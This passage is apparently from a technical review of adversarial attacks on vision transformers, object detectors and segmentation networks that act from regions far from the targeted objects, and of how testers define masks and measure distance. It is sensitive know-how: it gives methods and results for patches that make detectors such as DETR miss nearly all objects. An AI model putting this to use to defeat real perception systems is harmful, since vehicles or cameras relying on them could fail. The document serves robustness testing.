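Trained networks tend to meet these conditions. Designers choose a large $d$, and the normalisation layers and learned offsets before attention usually leave the tokens off-centre. Training also increases the weights. In DETR's encoder, the largest factor by which the combined query and key matrices can stretch a vector rose from about 1.3 before training to between 8 and 50 afterwards. A tester with access to the network's internals can check the conditions before starting any search.

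### A loss on the scores before softmax

Attention-Fool avoids the vanishing gradient by maximising the scores directly, before the softmax flattens their effect. For head $h$ in layer $l$, with $n$ tokens and the patch at token $p$, the quantity to maximise is

$$L^{hl} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s^{hl}_{jp}$$

For each attention head, the loss $L$ is the average score that all queries give to the patch's key. An attacker doesn't know in advance which head is easiest to redirect, so the method combines heads and layers with a smooth version of the maximum, $\log \sum e^{L}$, which favors redirecting a few heads completely over shifting all of them slightly. It also rescales the queries and keys in each head to an average length of 1. Without this rescaling, the attack is weaker than one that uses only the ordinary classification loss. On ViT-B, a transformer that classifies images, the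 unscaled attack left accuracy at 81.7 percent, while the ordinary one reduced it to 13.5 percent.

With rescaling and an ordinary loss added, a 16-by-16 patch in the top left corner reduced the accuracy of ViT-B, a transformer, from 85.0 to 0.1 percent. A patch of the same size left ResNet-50, a convolutional network, at 49.0 percent. When the researchers moved the patch to the centre, where the main object of a photograph tends to be, ResNet-50 fell to 31.1 percent and ViT-B stayed near zero at 0.2 percent. These models are classifiers, which return no boxes, but the comparison is direct evidence that the patch's position affected the convolutional network much more than the transformer.

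### The test on DETR

To test their attack on object detection, Lovisotto and colleagues resized 100 COCO images to 800 pixels on the shortest side and placed a 64-by-64 patch near the top left corner, centred on pixel (80, 80). The patch covered at most 0.64 percent of each image. They optimised it for 1,000 steps to make DETR classify everything as background. For DETR, they applied the attention loss only to the first encoder layer, because they suspected that large values from the convolutional backbone make that layer especially vulnerable.

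The table gives the mAP for four versions of DETR. The backbone in the dilated versions produces a grid twice as fine in each direction, resulting in at least 2,500 tokens instead of 625.

| Backbone | Clean image | Patch, ordinary loss | Patch, attention loss added | Same patch, one clean token restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.0 | 34.9 | 21.0 | 51.9 |
| ResNet-50, dilated | 54.3 | 17.7 | 7.3 | 52.9 |
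| ResNet-101 | 54.4 | 31.8 | 2.1 | 48.9 |
| ResNet-101, dilated | 56.7 | 34.7 | 4.2 | 56.6 |

The attention loss made the patch stronger in all four cases. It lowered the ResNet-101 version's score from 31.8 to 2.1, so almost every object disappeared, while the plain ResNet-50 version still scored 21.0. A patch trained with the attention loss alone, which never uses the detector's output, also brought the ResNet-101 version to 2.1. With a patch of 48 by 48 pixels, the scores rose to 9.8 for ResNet-101 and 34.9 for ResNet-50.

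The last column shows that the patch's influence travelled through attention. The researchers ran the backbone on the clean image and on the patched one, then replaced the single token centred on the patch with its clean counterpart. The backbone's convolutions spread the patch's influence over many tokens. ResNet-50 has a receptive field of 427 pixels, so about 100 tokens near the corner could differ from their clean versions. Restoring only one of them returned the mAP almost to its clean level. For patches trained with the ordinary loss, the same replacement raised the mAP only slightly, from 34.9 to 39.0 for ResNet-50, so those patches worked through other tokens.

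Two features of the test limit what can be concluded about non-local attacks. The test excluded only boxes that the patch covered by more than half, so a large object whose box reaches into the corner still counts, although its pixels changed. This can't explain a fall to 2.1, since most objects in COCO images are far from a patch of that size. The test also used only 100 images, which is few for a benchmark with 80 classes. The clean mAP of 53.0 is about 11 points above the 42.1 that DETR with ResNet-50 reaches on the full validation set, so the figures are comparable within the table but not with results from elsewhere.

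The test shows that a patch fixed in one corner can hide most objects, which fits the finding by Doan and colleagues that DETR is more susceptible than YOLOv5 to changes far from the object. The test results don't include mAP as a function of distance.

### Deformable attention

Standard attention is expensive, because 1,000 tokens need a million weights per head in every layer and the number grows with the square of the token count. Many newer detection transformers, such as Deformable DETR and DINO, use deformable attention instead, in which each query reads only a few points. The output for query $q$ is

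$$o_q = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_{qk}\, x(r_q + \Delta r_{qk})$$

where $r_q$ is the query's reference position in the image, $\Delta r_{qk}$ is an offset from it, and $x(\cdot)$ is the feature at the resulting point. $K$ is small, for example 4. A linear layer predicts both the offsets and the weights from the query token's own features. The weights still sum to 1, but the layer never compares the query with any key.

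Deformable attention removes the mechanism behind Attention-Fool. A patch in the corner has no score that it could raise for every query, and it contributes to a query only if one of that query's sampled points lands on it. These points vary with the query and the image. *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches* (Alam, Alouani et al., 2023) found that a patch of the older kind did little damage to Deformable DETR, even at larger sizes. The version published two years later, *Adversarial Attention Deficit* (Alam, Tarchoun et al., 2025), names the dynamic, image-dependent choice of points as the main reason.

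Deformable attention does not limit the size of its offsets, so a query's features can place a sampling point anywhere in the image. To redirect the points of a distant token, the attacker must first change that token's features, either through the backbone's convolutions or through earlier attention layers that already sample near the patch. How far the patch's influence extends therefore depends on these earlier changes, and the backbone's receptive field matters more than it does in DETR.

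### Paired patches

Alam and colleagues change a source patch until the points that all queries read move to a location the attacker has chosen. Their loss measures the squared distance between the points and that location, and a second term raises the scores from which the layer computes its weights. The attacker puts a target patch at the chosen location, optimised to increase the detector's error. If all of a query's points land on the target patch, the query's entire attention output comes from that patch.

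The experiments compared four versions of the attack on Deformable DETR. One only draws the model's sampling points towards a location, and another only drives them away from it. The third uses a single patch that both attracts the points to itself and increases the detector's error, and the fourth uses a pair of patches. Patch sizes ran from 12 by 12 to 48 by 48 pixels on images of 768 by 768 pixels, so even the largest size covers less than 0.4 percent of the image. The total altered area was about the same for one patch as for a pair. The single combined patch and the pair both reduced average precision to 0 percent. The versions that only moved points also did serious damage, but they needed larger patches.

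The pair is thus no stronger than a single patch in general. Its advantage is that the two jobs can be done in different places, which gives the attacker more freedom. This also makes testing harder, because a mask may need to consist of two separate regions. If a later test blocks only one of them, the detector could look robust when it isn't.

In these experiments, adding target patches made the attack stronger, which the researchers attribute to a shorter average distance from each pixel to the nearest target. Patches spread evenly over the image worked better than randomly placed ones, presumably for the same reason. Both results are consistent with the attack acting through a chain of steps in the features, in which tokens close to a patch are easier to redirect.

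The researchers optimised on 360 images and evaluated on only 40. They did not keep the patches away from objects, so some patches probably touched the boxes they affected. But an average precision of 0 percent requires the detector to miss nearly every object, and a few small patches can overlap only a few objects. Most of the effect must therefore have crossed unaltered parts of the image, although the experiment does not show how far.

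A second test used MVDeTr, a detector that locates pedestrians from seven cameras. It projects the features from all cameras onto a shared map of the ground, and its deformable attention samples points across views. Alam and colleagues reduced its accuracy score to 0 percent by changing 0.1 percent of the total image area, roughly three patches of 46 by 46 pixels among seven images of 1,280 by 720. The attack also worked when the source and target patches were in different cameras' images.

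The score in this test subtracts both missed and false detections from the number of real people. A detector that finds half of them and reports an equal number who are not there scores 0 percent, so that score doesn't mean that the detector missed everyone. The example images show both kinds of error. The cameras' views also overlap, and two patches in different images can be close together on the ground.

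### Faint noise over the whole image

The strongest reported results against detection transformers come from a different kind of attack, which adds faint noise to the whole image. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu, 2024; journal version 2026) adapted three standard attacks on image classifiers to four versions of DETR. The most effective one takes ten small gradient steps and limits how much each pixel can change. It reduced the mAP of DETR with ResNet-50 from 42.0 to 7.0 on COCO and from 37.8 to 3.4 on KITTI.

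One study measured transfer by making adversarial noise on one model, applying it to another, and dividing the second model's loss in mAP by the first's. With the ten-step attack on COCO, this ratio was between 94 and 109 percent among the DETR versions, but only about half for Faster R-CNN. On KITTI it was about 80 percent. A tester can therefore learn a good deal about a DETR model's close relatives from a result on that model, but less about a convolutional detector. Attention is an obvious possible cause of the shared weakness, but the DETR models also share their decoder and training method.

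Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, tested an attack called AFOG on twelve detection transformers with up to a billion parameters. Ten steps of the attack, changing no colour value by more than about 8/255, reduced the mAP of DETR with ResNet-50 from 42.1 to 4.1. The attack learns a map that strengthens the noise at some pixels and weakens it at others. This map is separate from the detector's own attention, and the loss depends only on boxes and classes. The map first concentrates on the main objects and then spreads to their surroundings, including the sky above a boat in one example.

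The attack changed the detector's attention as a by-product. In the clean image, a token on an elephant drew mainly on the rest of the elephant, but by the eighth step that pattern had gone. In images where the attack failed, both the pattern and the boxes remained. In one of these failures, the noise became concentrated around a distant person on the left and produced many ghost detections there. The detector still found the main subject, so strong noise in one region had a mostly local effect, even in a transformer.

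The next attack, *Corrupting Attention* (August 2026), targets the attention scores. It runs the detector on the clean image, selects the tokens inside the detected boxes, and saves their attention scores from the last encoder layer. It then constructs a wrong set of scores and adjusts the noise until the detector's scores approach it. The loss contains no boxes or classes. In the simplest version, the wrong scores are all equal, so each object token would receive a plain average of the entire image. The other three versions reverse the order of the saved scores, shuffle them, or move the highest score to the least relevant token.

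On the 5,000 COCO validation images, with perturbations capped at 8/255 and ten attack steps, the attack that equalizes attention scores reduced the mAP of DETR with ResNet-50 from 42.1 to 0.97. Other versions of the attack reduced it to between 1.3 and 2.6, while random noise of the same size reduced it only to 39.9. On a version of DINO, which uses deformable attention, the best variant reduced the mAP from 56.8 to 1.4 by changing the weights on the few points that each query samples. Random noise reduced it only to 56.2.

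The experiment also supports Lovisotto and colleagues' explanation for weak gradients. Applying the same loss after the softmax lowered the mAP only to 8.0, compared with 0.97 when the researchers applied it before. The choice of layer had a smaller effect. When they attacked a single layer, the resulting mAP ranged from 0.97 for the last layer, which feeds the decoder, to 7.4 for the third.

The attack in *Corrupting Attention* alters the whole image, including the objects, so it shows that these detectors' attention is fragile but not that remote changes alone are enough to disrupt it. Noise on an object changes the object's own queries, which a distant perturbation can't do directly. *Corrupting Attention* also reports no run in which only the attention weights, or only the other features, were restored to their clean state. Without such a run, it is unknown how much of the collapse comes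 from the weights, because any noise that changes the attention scores also changes the tokens from which the layer computes them.

Noise spread over the whole image breaks convolutional detectors as thoroughly as attention-based ones. In tests by Yahn and colleagues on PASCAL VOC, it cut the mAP of YOLOv3, SSD and Faster R-CNN from between 67 and 83 to below 3. So a detector's failure under such noise doesn't show whether it is vulnerable to perturbations far from the object.

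Whole-image noise also does not correctly rank detectors by their vulnerability to small patches. Under the noise of *Corrupting Attention*, the ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 versions of DETR were practically equal at 0.97 and 0.93 mAP. Under the corner patch of Lovisotto and colleagues, they scored 21.0 and 2.1. A tester who compared the two models only under whole-image noise could pick the one that loses almost all objects to a small patch in a corner.

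The comparison tables in these papers can also mislead. They list Attention-Fool at 21.0 mAP beside figures near 1 for DETR with ResNet-50, but the 21.0 comes from the 100-image set, where the clean mAP is 53.0, and from a patch that covered less than 1 percent of the image. Only the Attention-Fool row is relevant to non-local attacks.

### Attention in YOLO models

The name YOLO no longer implies a convolutional detector. *YOLOv12* (Tian, Ye and Doermann, 2025) presents a detector built around attention that matches the speed of earlier convolutional versions. The smallest model reaches 40.6 mAP on COCO and takes 1.64 milliseconds per image on a T4 GPU.

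YOLOv12 saves time by limiting which tokens can exchange information. According to *A Review of YOLOv12* (2025), its area attention divides the feature map into equal, non-overlapping horizontal or vertical strips, and each token attends only to tokens in its own strip. *VajraV1* (2025) reports that the fourth stage of the backbone uses four strips, so each token in an attention layer there can attend to only a quarter of the map. The two largest models have 16 attention modules, eight in the fourth stage and eight in the fifth.

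For a 640-pixel image, the fourth stage has a grid of 40 by 40 tokens, and a horizontal strip of 10 by 40 tokens covers 160 by 640 pixels. In one attention layer, a token on the far left of the strip can attend to a token on the far right, 600 pixels away, but not to a token just across the strip's border. Influence still crosses the borders through convolutions between the attention layers and through any block that uses fewer strips. With a single strip, area attention becomes ordinary attention over the whole map.

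If the attention layers carry a distant mask's influence to the object, a mask in the same strip as the object should do more damage than a mask at the same distance in another strip. With horizontal strips, for example, a mask beside a car should do more damage than one above it. If both positions work equally well, convolution or a whole-image layer is the more likely path. The number and direction of the strips are set for each block, so the tester should read them from the model's configuration instead of assuming four strips. None of these papers reports a non-local attack on YOLOv12, so this prediction is untested.

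### Predicting reach when a detector has attention

Calculating a detector's theoretical reach starts with listing its attention layers and noting whether a query in each can attend to the entire feature map, a strip of it, or a few predicted points. If any layer attends to the entire map, the theoretical reach is the whole image. For such a detector, the useful measure is how much the attention scores must change for an attack to succeed.

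For standard and area attention, the tester can save the queries and keys from the clean image and compute the scores between the tokens inside a box and the tokens under a proposed mask. The formula for $a'$ then gives the rise in score needed to give the strongest token under the mask half the weight. Comparing this rise across positions identifies promising places for the mask before any search begins. The comparison should use scores rather than weights, since very small weights can round to zero in the low-precision arithmetic that many detectors use. FlashAttention, the fast routine that YOLOv12 depends on, never stores the full table of weights, so the tester has to compute it separately from the saved queries and keys.

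The estimate shows how much change is necessary, but not whether any pattern in the mask can produce it. It also treats each layer separately, although a small shift in one layer can grow in the next. Like the gradient estimate, it can be used to rank positions for the search but not to prove any of them safe.

For deformable attention, the equivalent is a plot of the points that the object's tokens sample in each layer. If some of these points lie far from the object on the clean image, a mask placed over them can change what the object's tokens receive without moving the points. If all of them stay close to the object, a distant mask has to move them first, and the backbone's receptive field around those tokens shows whether convolution can help it do so.

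Once a search has found a perturbation that changes a distant box, the tester can trace the path by restoring clean values, as with a pooling layer, but for the tokens under the mask at the encoder's input. Lovisotto and colleagues did this with a single token. If the box doesn't revert, the backbone has probably spread the change to other tokens, and the tester can restore progressively wider blocks around the mask until the box reverts. In a detector whose decoder sees only the encoder's output, restoring all tokens must revert the box, so if it doesn't, the restoration contains an error.

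## Setting the region and measuring its distance

Gradient maps and attention scores can help show where a mask might work, but they do not determine its shape. Before the search starts, the tester has to choose the mask and a way to measure its distance from the boxes. Both choices strongly affect the result. In one experiment, the same attack on the same network changed 64 percent of the target pixels when the mask could touch the objects and none when it had to stay 100 pixels away.

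### Choosing the mask

The simplest mask is half of the image. Doan and colleagues forced the perturbation to zero in the left half, let the search change the right half, and looked for errors on the left. This mask can be set without knowing where the objects are, and a car on the left clearly keeps its original pixels. However, the distance to the perturbed half varies between boxes. In a KITTI image, about 1,240 pixels wide, a car at the left edge may be 500 pixels away and a cyclist beside the midline only 5, so an average over the left half mixes near and far effects. Boxes that cross the midline have to be left out.

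A small patch in a fixed corner, like the 64-by-64 patch that Lovisotto and colleagues used on DETR, is closer to something a person could put into a scene. Its area and position stay the same for every image, so it suits comparisons between detectors. The gap between the patch and the objects still varies from image to image, and the tester must drop images with an object in that corner. A fixed position can also miss the places where the detector is weakest.

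The mask can instead consist of background only. This is realistic for a street, where an attacker can put a sticker on a building but not on a passing car. Li and colleagues placed faint background patches where the gradient was strongest, at a distance from the object of at least a fifth of its longest side, and then enlarged them. One patch could work against several objects if they were close together, so the method needed 1.2 patches per object in the most crowded images, compared with 3 in the most spread-out ones.

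A background mask needs a label for every pixel, which a detector does not provide. The tester also has to remove the target boxes from the mask, because the boxes contain background pixels too.

The mask can also be another object. Li and Shafto (2024), in *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks*, altered one object to make a detector fail on another that did not overlap it. Their motive was legal, since someone who puts a sticker on a bench can deny having meant to hide the stop sign next to it. For most combinations of detector and attack, success was slightly lower when they perturbed an object than when they perturbed an arbitrary square of the same size at the same distance.

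The last option is to allow changes everywhere beyond a chosen gap $d$:

$$M_d = \{\,p : \mathrm{dist}(p, b) \ge d \ \text{ for every box } b \in B\,\}$$

Here $B$ is the set of boxes the perturbation must avoid. It can contain only the boxes under attack or every box in the clean prediction. The first choice lets the attacker alter neighbouring objects, and the second may leave the mask almost empty in a crowded street scene, so the tester should record which one they used.

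This mask is unrealistic, since an attacker can't repaint a whole street, but it comes closest to a worst case. If a thorough search over $M_{100}$ finds no successful attack, a small sticker 100 pixels away is unlikely to succeed either. The masks are nested, so every perturbation that fits in $M_{100}$ also fits in $M_{50}$, and a perfect search can never do better at the larger distance. If the measured success rises with $d$, the search at the smaller distance stopped too early.

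### Leaks through resizing and compression

Pixels outside the mask must stay identical in the network's input, which rarely has the same pixel values as the image file. Most software decodes a compressed file, resizes the image, pads it to a standard shape and rescales the colours. Several of these steps can carry a change across the edge of the mask, in which case part of the apparent non-local effect is local.

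Resizing an image can spread a perturbation past the edge of its region, because it computes each new pixel from several old ones. When a smoothing bilinear filter halves an image, each output pixel draws on four input pixels along each axis. A change that starts at input column 100 should then start at output column 50, but it also reaches column 49. With a bicubic filter, it reaches column 48. This spread matters little when the region is 100 pixels from the object, but it makes a 1-pixel gap meaningless.

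JPEG compression spreads changes farther. It works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and usually stores colour at half resolution, so a colour block covers 16 by 16. Rounding can alter every pixel in a block, so a change at one edge of a colour block can show up 15 pixels away. If the mask's edges lie on multiples of 16 in the image being compressed, almost no change leaks past the mask. Video compression is harder to control because it copies blocks from one frame to the next.

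Steps such as automatic contrast have unlimited range because they adjust every pixel using a statistic computed from the whole image. A bright patch in one corner can therefore change the colours of a car in another.

To check for any of these, the tester runs the clean and the altered image through the complete preparation and subtracts the two arrays just before the first layer. The real mask is every position where the difference is not zero. If this mask overlaps a target box, the result is not evidence of a non-local effect. If it is larger than the intended mask, the tester must measure the gap from its actual edge. Adding the perturbation directly to the network's input avoids the problem, although a perturbation found this way may not survive being saved as a compressed file.

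The network's input is also the right scale for distances, because the receptive field is measured in input pixels. Shrinking an image from 1,280 to 640 pixels in width halves every gap.

### The distance objective of Doan and colleagues

Doan and colleagues wanted their search to prefer perturbations far from any object, so they wrote distance into a score that a genetic algorithm, which improves perturbations by mutation and selection, tries to maximise. The score takes four steps:

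1. For every pixel, find the distance to the centre of the nearest box in the clean prediction.

2. Average these distances over the image. For each pixel inside a box, or inside a buffer of width $\epsilon$ around it, replace the distance with minus this average. This is the penalty for touching an object.

3. Multiply each pixel's value by the intensity of the change there, which is the largest change among its three colour values.

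4. Add up the products and divide by a number of pixels.

With $D_p$ for the value after step 2, $I_p$ for the intensity and $N$ for the pixel count, the score is

$$\mathrm{obj}_{dist} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p I_p D_p$$

Dividing by $N$ should stop a search from scoring well with many small changes close to an object, but whether it does depends on which pixels are counted in $N$. In an image of 100 by 40 pixels with one small box, suppose perturbation A changes a single pixel by 10, at 70 pixels from the box's centre. Perturbation B changes 100 pixels by 10 each, all about 12 pixels from the centre and outside the buffer. The sums are 700 for A and 12,000 for B.

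If $N$ counts the changed pixels, A scores 700 and B scores 120, which is the intended order. If $N$ counts the unchanged pixels, A scores 700 / 3,999, or 0.18, and B scores 12,000 / 3,900, or 3.1. This reverses the order, so the search would favour the perturbation next to the object.

The published pseudocode sums over pixels where the change is not zero, so it counts perturbed pixels. But it labels the result as the number of unperturbed pixels, and the accompanying text also describes dividing by that number. Implementing the wording instead of the formula reverses the ranking.

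The penalty in step 2 has a misprint with a similar effect. The pseudocode stores the negative average as "neg.avg" and then assigns *minus* neg.avg to pixels inside a box, so the two minus signs cancel. Doan and colleagues have the same double minus in both the PDF and web versions of their paper, although their text clearly calls for a negative value.

In the example, if the box's centre is 20 pixels from the left edge and halfway up, the average distance is about 37 pixels. A change of 10 to one pixel inside the box should score −370. The printed formula gives +370, three times the score of perturbation B, which changes no pixels inside the box. The program that produced the results may not contain the misprint, but anyone who reimplements the score should test it on a pixel inside a box.

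Doan and colleagues also describe successful perturbations with a score of around 0.5, which seems too low. Their perturbations are whole numbers between −255 and 255, so every changed pixel has an intensity of at least 1, and distances in a KITTI image run to hundreds of pixels. The formula should give values in the hundreds or thousands unless the penalties inside boxes cancel almost the whole sum. They probably scaled the scores, but the paper does not mention any scaling. Dividing by the number of unchanged pixels would also make the scores smaller. A score of 0.5 therefore does not translate into pixels, and comparing it with scores from another implementation would be a mistake.

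### Why the score is not a distance

The corrected score still does not measure how far away a perturbation is, because it also depends on intensity. Doubling the intensity of perturbation A doubles its score from 700 to 1,400, even though its position is unchanged. A change of 100 at 10 pixels from the centre scores the same as a change of 10 at 100 pixels. The search has a separate objective that keeps the perturbation small, so the two objectives partly conflict.

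Dividing by the count also means that adding a changed pixel can lower the score. If perturbation A gains a second pixel, 80 pixels from the centre and changed by only 1, the score falls from 700 to (700 + 80) / 2 = 390, although the new pixel is fainter and farther away than the first. The score is higher for a few strong changes than for many weak ones, wherever they are.

Measuring from the centre of a box exaggerates a pixel's distance from a large object. A pixel just beyond the side of a bus 300 pixels wide is about 150 pixels from the bus's centre, while one just beyond the side of a cyclist 20 pixels wide is about 10 pixels from the cyclist's centre, though both are next to an object. The nearest box may also not be the one that changed, and the score ignores ghost detections because they have no box in the clean prediction. The score can still be useful for steering a search, but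 the distance in the test record has to be measured another way.

### Plainer measures of distance

The gap is the most direct measure. When the mask and the box are both rectangles, the tester takes the horizontal space between them, $g_x$, and the vertical space, $g_y$, and sets either to zero if the two rectangles overlap along that axis. The gap is then

$$g = \sqrt{g_x^2 + g_y^2}$$

The gap doesn't depend on intensity and can be compared directly with the predicted reach. Its weakness is that it depends only on the changed pixel nearest the box. If a search changes 10,000 pixels on the far side of the image and one pixel beside the box, the gap is 1.

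An intensity-weighted mean distance describes where most of the change lies:

$$\bar d = \frac{\sum_p I_p d_p}{\sum_p I_p}$$

where $d_p$ is the distance from pixel $p$ to the affected box. The intensity appears above and below the line, so doubling it has no effect. But the mean can hide the pixel that matters. With 99 equally strong changes 200 pixels away and one 2 pixels away, it is 198. The two numbers belong together, with the gap first, because the gap is what rules out a local explanation.

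The table applies these measures to perturbations A and B for a 10×10-pixel box. The mean uses distances to the centre so that the figures match those above.

| Measure | A: one pixel | B: 100 pixels | Intensity doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of Doan and colleagues, changed pixels counted | 700 | 120 | 1,400 and 240 |
| Gap in pixels | 65 | about 5 | no change |
| Weighted mean distance in pixels | 70 | 12 | no change |
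| Mean distance as a share of the diagonal | 0.65 | 0.11 | no change |

Dividing a distance by the image diagonal makes it comparable across images of different sizes. This suits questions about a scene, such as whether a sticker at the edge of the frame matters. It is of little use for studying the network, because a convolutional detector with a fixed receptive field covers the same number of pixels in a large image as in a small one. The same fraction of the diagonal can therefore fall inside the receptive field at one resolution and outside it at another.

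For convolutional detectors, it is better to measure the gap as a fraction of the distance from a unit to the edge of its receptive field. In the torchvision ResNet-50, the field extends 213 pixels to each side, so a gap of 150 pixels gives a ratio of 0.7. If the ratio is above 1, the convolutions of that feature extractor cannot be responsible for the effect, and the tester should look for a global path. The ratio has no meaning for a detector with attention over the whole image, because its receptive field has no edge.

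Li and colleagues divided the distance by the object's longest edge, so the same gap in pixels counts as larger beside a small object than beside a large one. This can confuse comparisons between objects of different sizes. Their minimum distance, a fifth of the longest edge, is 6 pixels for an object 30 pixels long and 60 pixels for one 300 pixels long. They found small objects much easier to disturb. With Faster R-CNN on ResNet-50, the attack cut the mAP at an IoU of 0.5 from 20.1 to 2.7 for the smallest quarter of objects, and from 70.4 to 64.3 for the largest. They suggest that small objects leave more room for context within a layer's fixed kernel, but the smaller pixel distance probably explains some of the difference too.

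### A sweep over distance on street scenes

The most careful published test of different distances between the perturbed region and the objects it targets is on semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, rather than on detection. *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2019) uses Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes recorded from a car, and splits its 19 classes into 11 static ones, such as road, building and sky, and 8 dynamic ones, such as person, car and bicycle. The attack could change only static pixels at least $d$ pixels from any dynamic object. It aimed to make the network label every dynamic pixel as the nearest background class, so a car on a road would be labeled road.

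The loss had two parts. One pushed the target pixels towards their new label, and the other held all remaining pixels at the labels the network had predicted on the clean image. The attack used no ground-truth labels. The second part limited changes outside the target region, where more than 95 percent of pixels kept their labels.

The test used 150 validation images in which vehicles covered at least 8 percent of the area. The researchers halved each image's width and height to 1,024 by 512 pixels, cut off the bottom 62 rows, which show the recording car, and stretched the rest back to full height. They added the perturbation only after these steps, so resizing could not spread it outside its region. A gap of 150 pixels in their results corresponds to 300 pixels horizontally in the original image, or about 264 vertically.

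The attack took up to 100 gradient steps and stopped early once it had succeeded on 90 percent of the target pixels. Each step changed a pixel by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the total change had an $L_\infty$ norm of at most 0.5. A second version took steps of fixed $L_2$ length. The table gives the percentage of target pixels that took on the attacker's label, with the $L_\infty$ version before the slash and the $L_2$ version after it.

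| Network | No gap | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 64 / 36 | 2 / 2 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 1 |
| DRN | 86 / 64 | 22 / 17 | 3 / 3 | 1 / 0 |
| DANet | 90 / 79 | 81 / 71 | 43 / 26 | 10 / 7 |
| PSPNet | 90 / 84 | 73 / 73 | 60 / 56 | 23 / 20 |
| PSANet | 90 / 82 | 71 / 75 | 65 / 66 | 47 / 44 |

The $L_2$ figures for PSPNet at 100 and 150 pixels come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 23 and 0 instead, but 23 is also the $L_\infty$ figure at 150 pixels, so the main text probably contains a copying error.

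FCN is a plain convolutional network on a ResNet-50, and the attack on it collapsed within 50 pixels. DRN widens its field with dilated convolutions and was no longer vulnerable by about 100 pixels. The other three networks gather information from the whole image. PSPNet pools features over large regions, and PSANet and DANet weigh every position against every other. At 150 pixels, the attack still turned 47 percent of PSANet's target pixels into background, the class the attacker wanted. In total, 75 percent of the target pixels lost their original label.

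In Nakka and Salzmann's results, a network's sensitivity to indirect attacks seems to depend more on how it gathers context than on its accuracy, although they conclude that more accurate networks are more sensitive. On clean images FCN and DANet are almost equally accurate, at 0.66 and 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but at a gap of 100 pixels the attack succeeded on none of FCN's target pixels and 43 percent of DANet's. U-Net, an older convolutional network without attention that scored 0.34, was as vulnerable as PSANet, with success rates of 70, 60 and 47 percent at gaps of 50, 100 and 150 pixels.

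The perturbations in this sweep were large. At gaps of 50 pixels or more, the largest change in the $L_\infty$ version averaged 0.25 to 0.49 of the full colour range (64 to 125 of 255 levels), depending on the network and the gap. In the $L_2$ version it averaged 0.13 to 0.58 (33 to 148 levels). When the mask could touch the objects, an attack capped at 0.01, or under 3 levels, succeeded on 85 percent of PSANet's target pixels and 29 percent of FCN's. There is no corresponding figure for noise this faint at a distance.

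A value of 90 means that the attack stopped early because it had reached its quota, so PSPNet, PSANet and DANet may differ at gap 0 by more than the table shows.

A larger gap also leaves a smaller mask, so some of the decline with distance comes from the smaller area, and the sweep does not separate the two effects. The paper does not list the areas, but the $L_2$ norms allow a rough estimate. In the $L_\infty$ attack on FCN, the norm fell from 43 at a gap of 50 pixels to 22 at 150, while the largest change stayed at 0.38. If the typical change per pixel also stayed the same, the norm is proportional to the square root of the area, so the mask at 150 pixels was about a quarter the size of the one at 50.

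### Small regions in the same networks

Two further attacks by Nakka and Salzmann show how much area matters. In the first, the search picks its own region. The researchers divided the static part of the image into blocks of 60 by 120 pixels, with masks $M_1, \dots, M_T$, and added a penalty to the loss:

$$\lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert M_t \odot \delta \rVert_2$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The norms are not squared, so shrinking a weak block all the way to zero saves as much as shrinking a strong block by the same amount, and the search ends up with a few active blocks. The researchers kept the strongest ones and ran the attack again on those alone, without the penalty.

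With a quarter of the static area still perturbed, the attack succeeded on 78 percent of PSANet's target pixels and 12 percent of FCN's. With a twentieth still perturbed, the figures were 44 and 1 percent. The perturbed blocks could lie right beside the objects because there was no minimum gap between them. The result shows where a network is sensitive, and a tester could use the same penalty inside $M_d$ to find promising places for a small patch.

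The other attack used one patch for all images, fixed at the centre because learning its position as well made training unstable. The researchers trained the patch on 100 images and tested it on 400. A patch of 51 by 102 pixels, 1 percent of the image, changed the labels of 37 percent of all pixels in PSANet and 2 percent in FCN. In PSPNet, which was very vulnerable in the sweep, this patch changed only 3 percent of labels, but one covering 9 percent of the image changed 83 percent. PSPNet could therefore have looked either robust or fragile in a test with a single patch size, depending on the size chosen.

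### From segmentation to detection

Influence travels along the same paths in both tasks. Detectors use the same feature extractors, and the contrast between FCN and the networks with global modules agrees with the earlier evidence on receptive fields and attention. FCN also shows that the theoretical receptive field can overstate how far an attack reaches, since the attack failed at a gap of 100 pixels even though that was well within the theoretical field of its ResNet-50.

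The percentages do not transfer to detectors, because a detector returns boxes rather than pixel labels. A car may still be recognizable in a segmentation after 47 percent of its pixels change label, but a detector keeps or drops the car's box depending on whether one score crosses a threshold. A detector could lose every car under a perturbation that leaves the segmentation mostly intact, or keep them all when half the pixel labels change. The segmentation attack also had to keep the rest of the scene unchanged, which an attacker who only wants to hide a car from a detector does not need to do.

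The gap $d$ also has a different meaning, because Nakka and Salzmann measured it from the objects' pixels, while people testing detectors measure it from the edge of the bounding box, which is usually farther out. The average target pixel was also farther from the mask than $d$. For example, the middle of a car 200 pixels wide is 100 pixels from either side, so a mask 50 pixels to the side of the car is 150 pixels from the middle.

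### Sweeps on detectors

In an early sweep on five versions of Faster R-CNN, Li and colleagues found that the attack weakened steadily as the background patches moved farther away. In their example with a ResNet-152, as the distance grew from 0.2 to 0.6 of the longest edge, the detector again found a person the attack had hidden.

Li and Shafto ran a larger experiment on COCO with YOLOv3, SSD, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN. They picked a random target object and placed a square region beside it, level with its centre. The square's side was 10, 30, 50 or 70 percent of the image's width or height, and the gap between the square and the target was 1, 5, 10 or 20 percent. They tested each of the 16 combinations on 200 images with 200 attack steps, and the attack could change pixels in the square to any valid colour. They counted an attack as successful if the detector no longer produced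 a box matching the target, with the IoU and confidence thresholds both set to 0.3.

When the square's side was more than half the image's side and the gap was below 5 percent, the attack that aimed to remove the target almost always succeeded on YOLOv3 and SSD. On the other three detectors, an attack that raised the error for all objects did better and hit the chosen target in more than 25 percent of cases. RetinaNet has one stage, like YOLOv3 and SSD, but was as resistant as the two-stage detectors.

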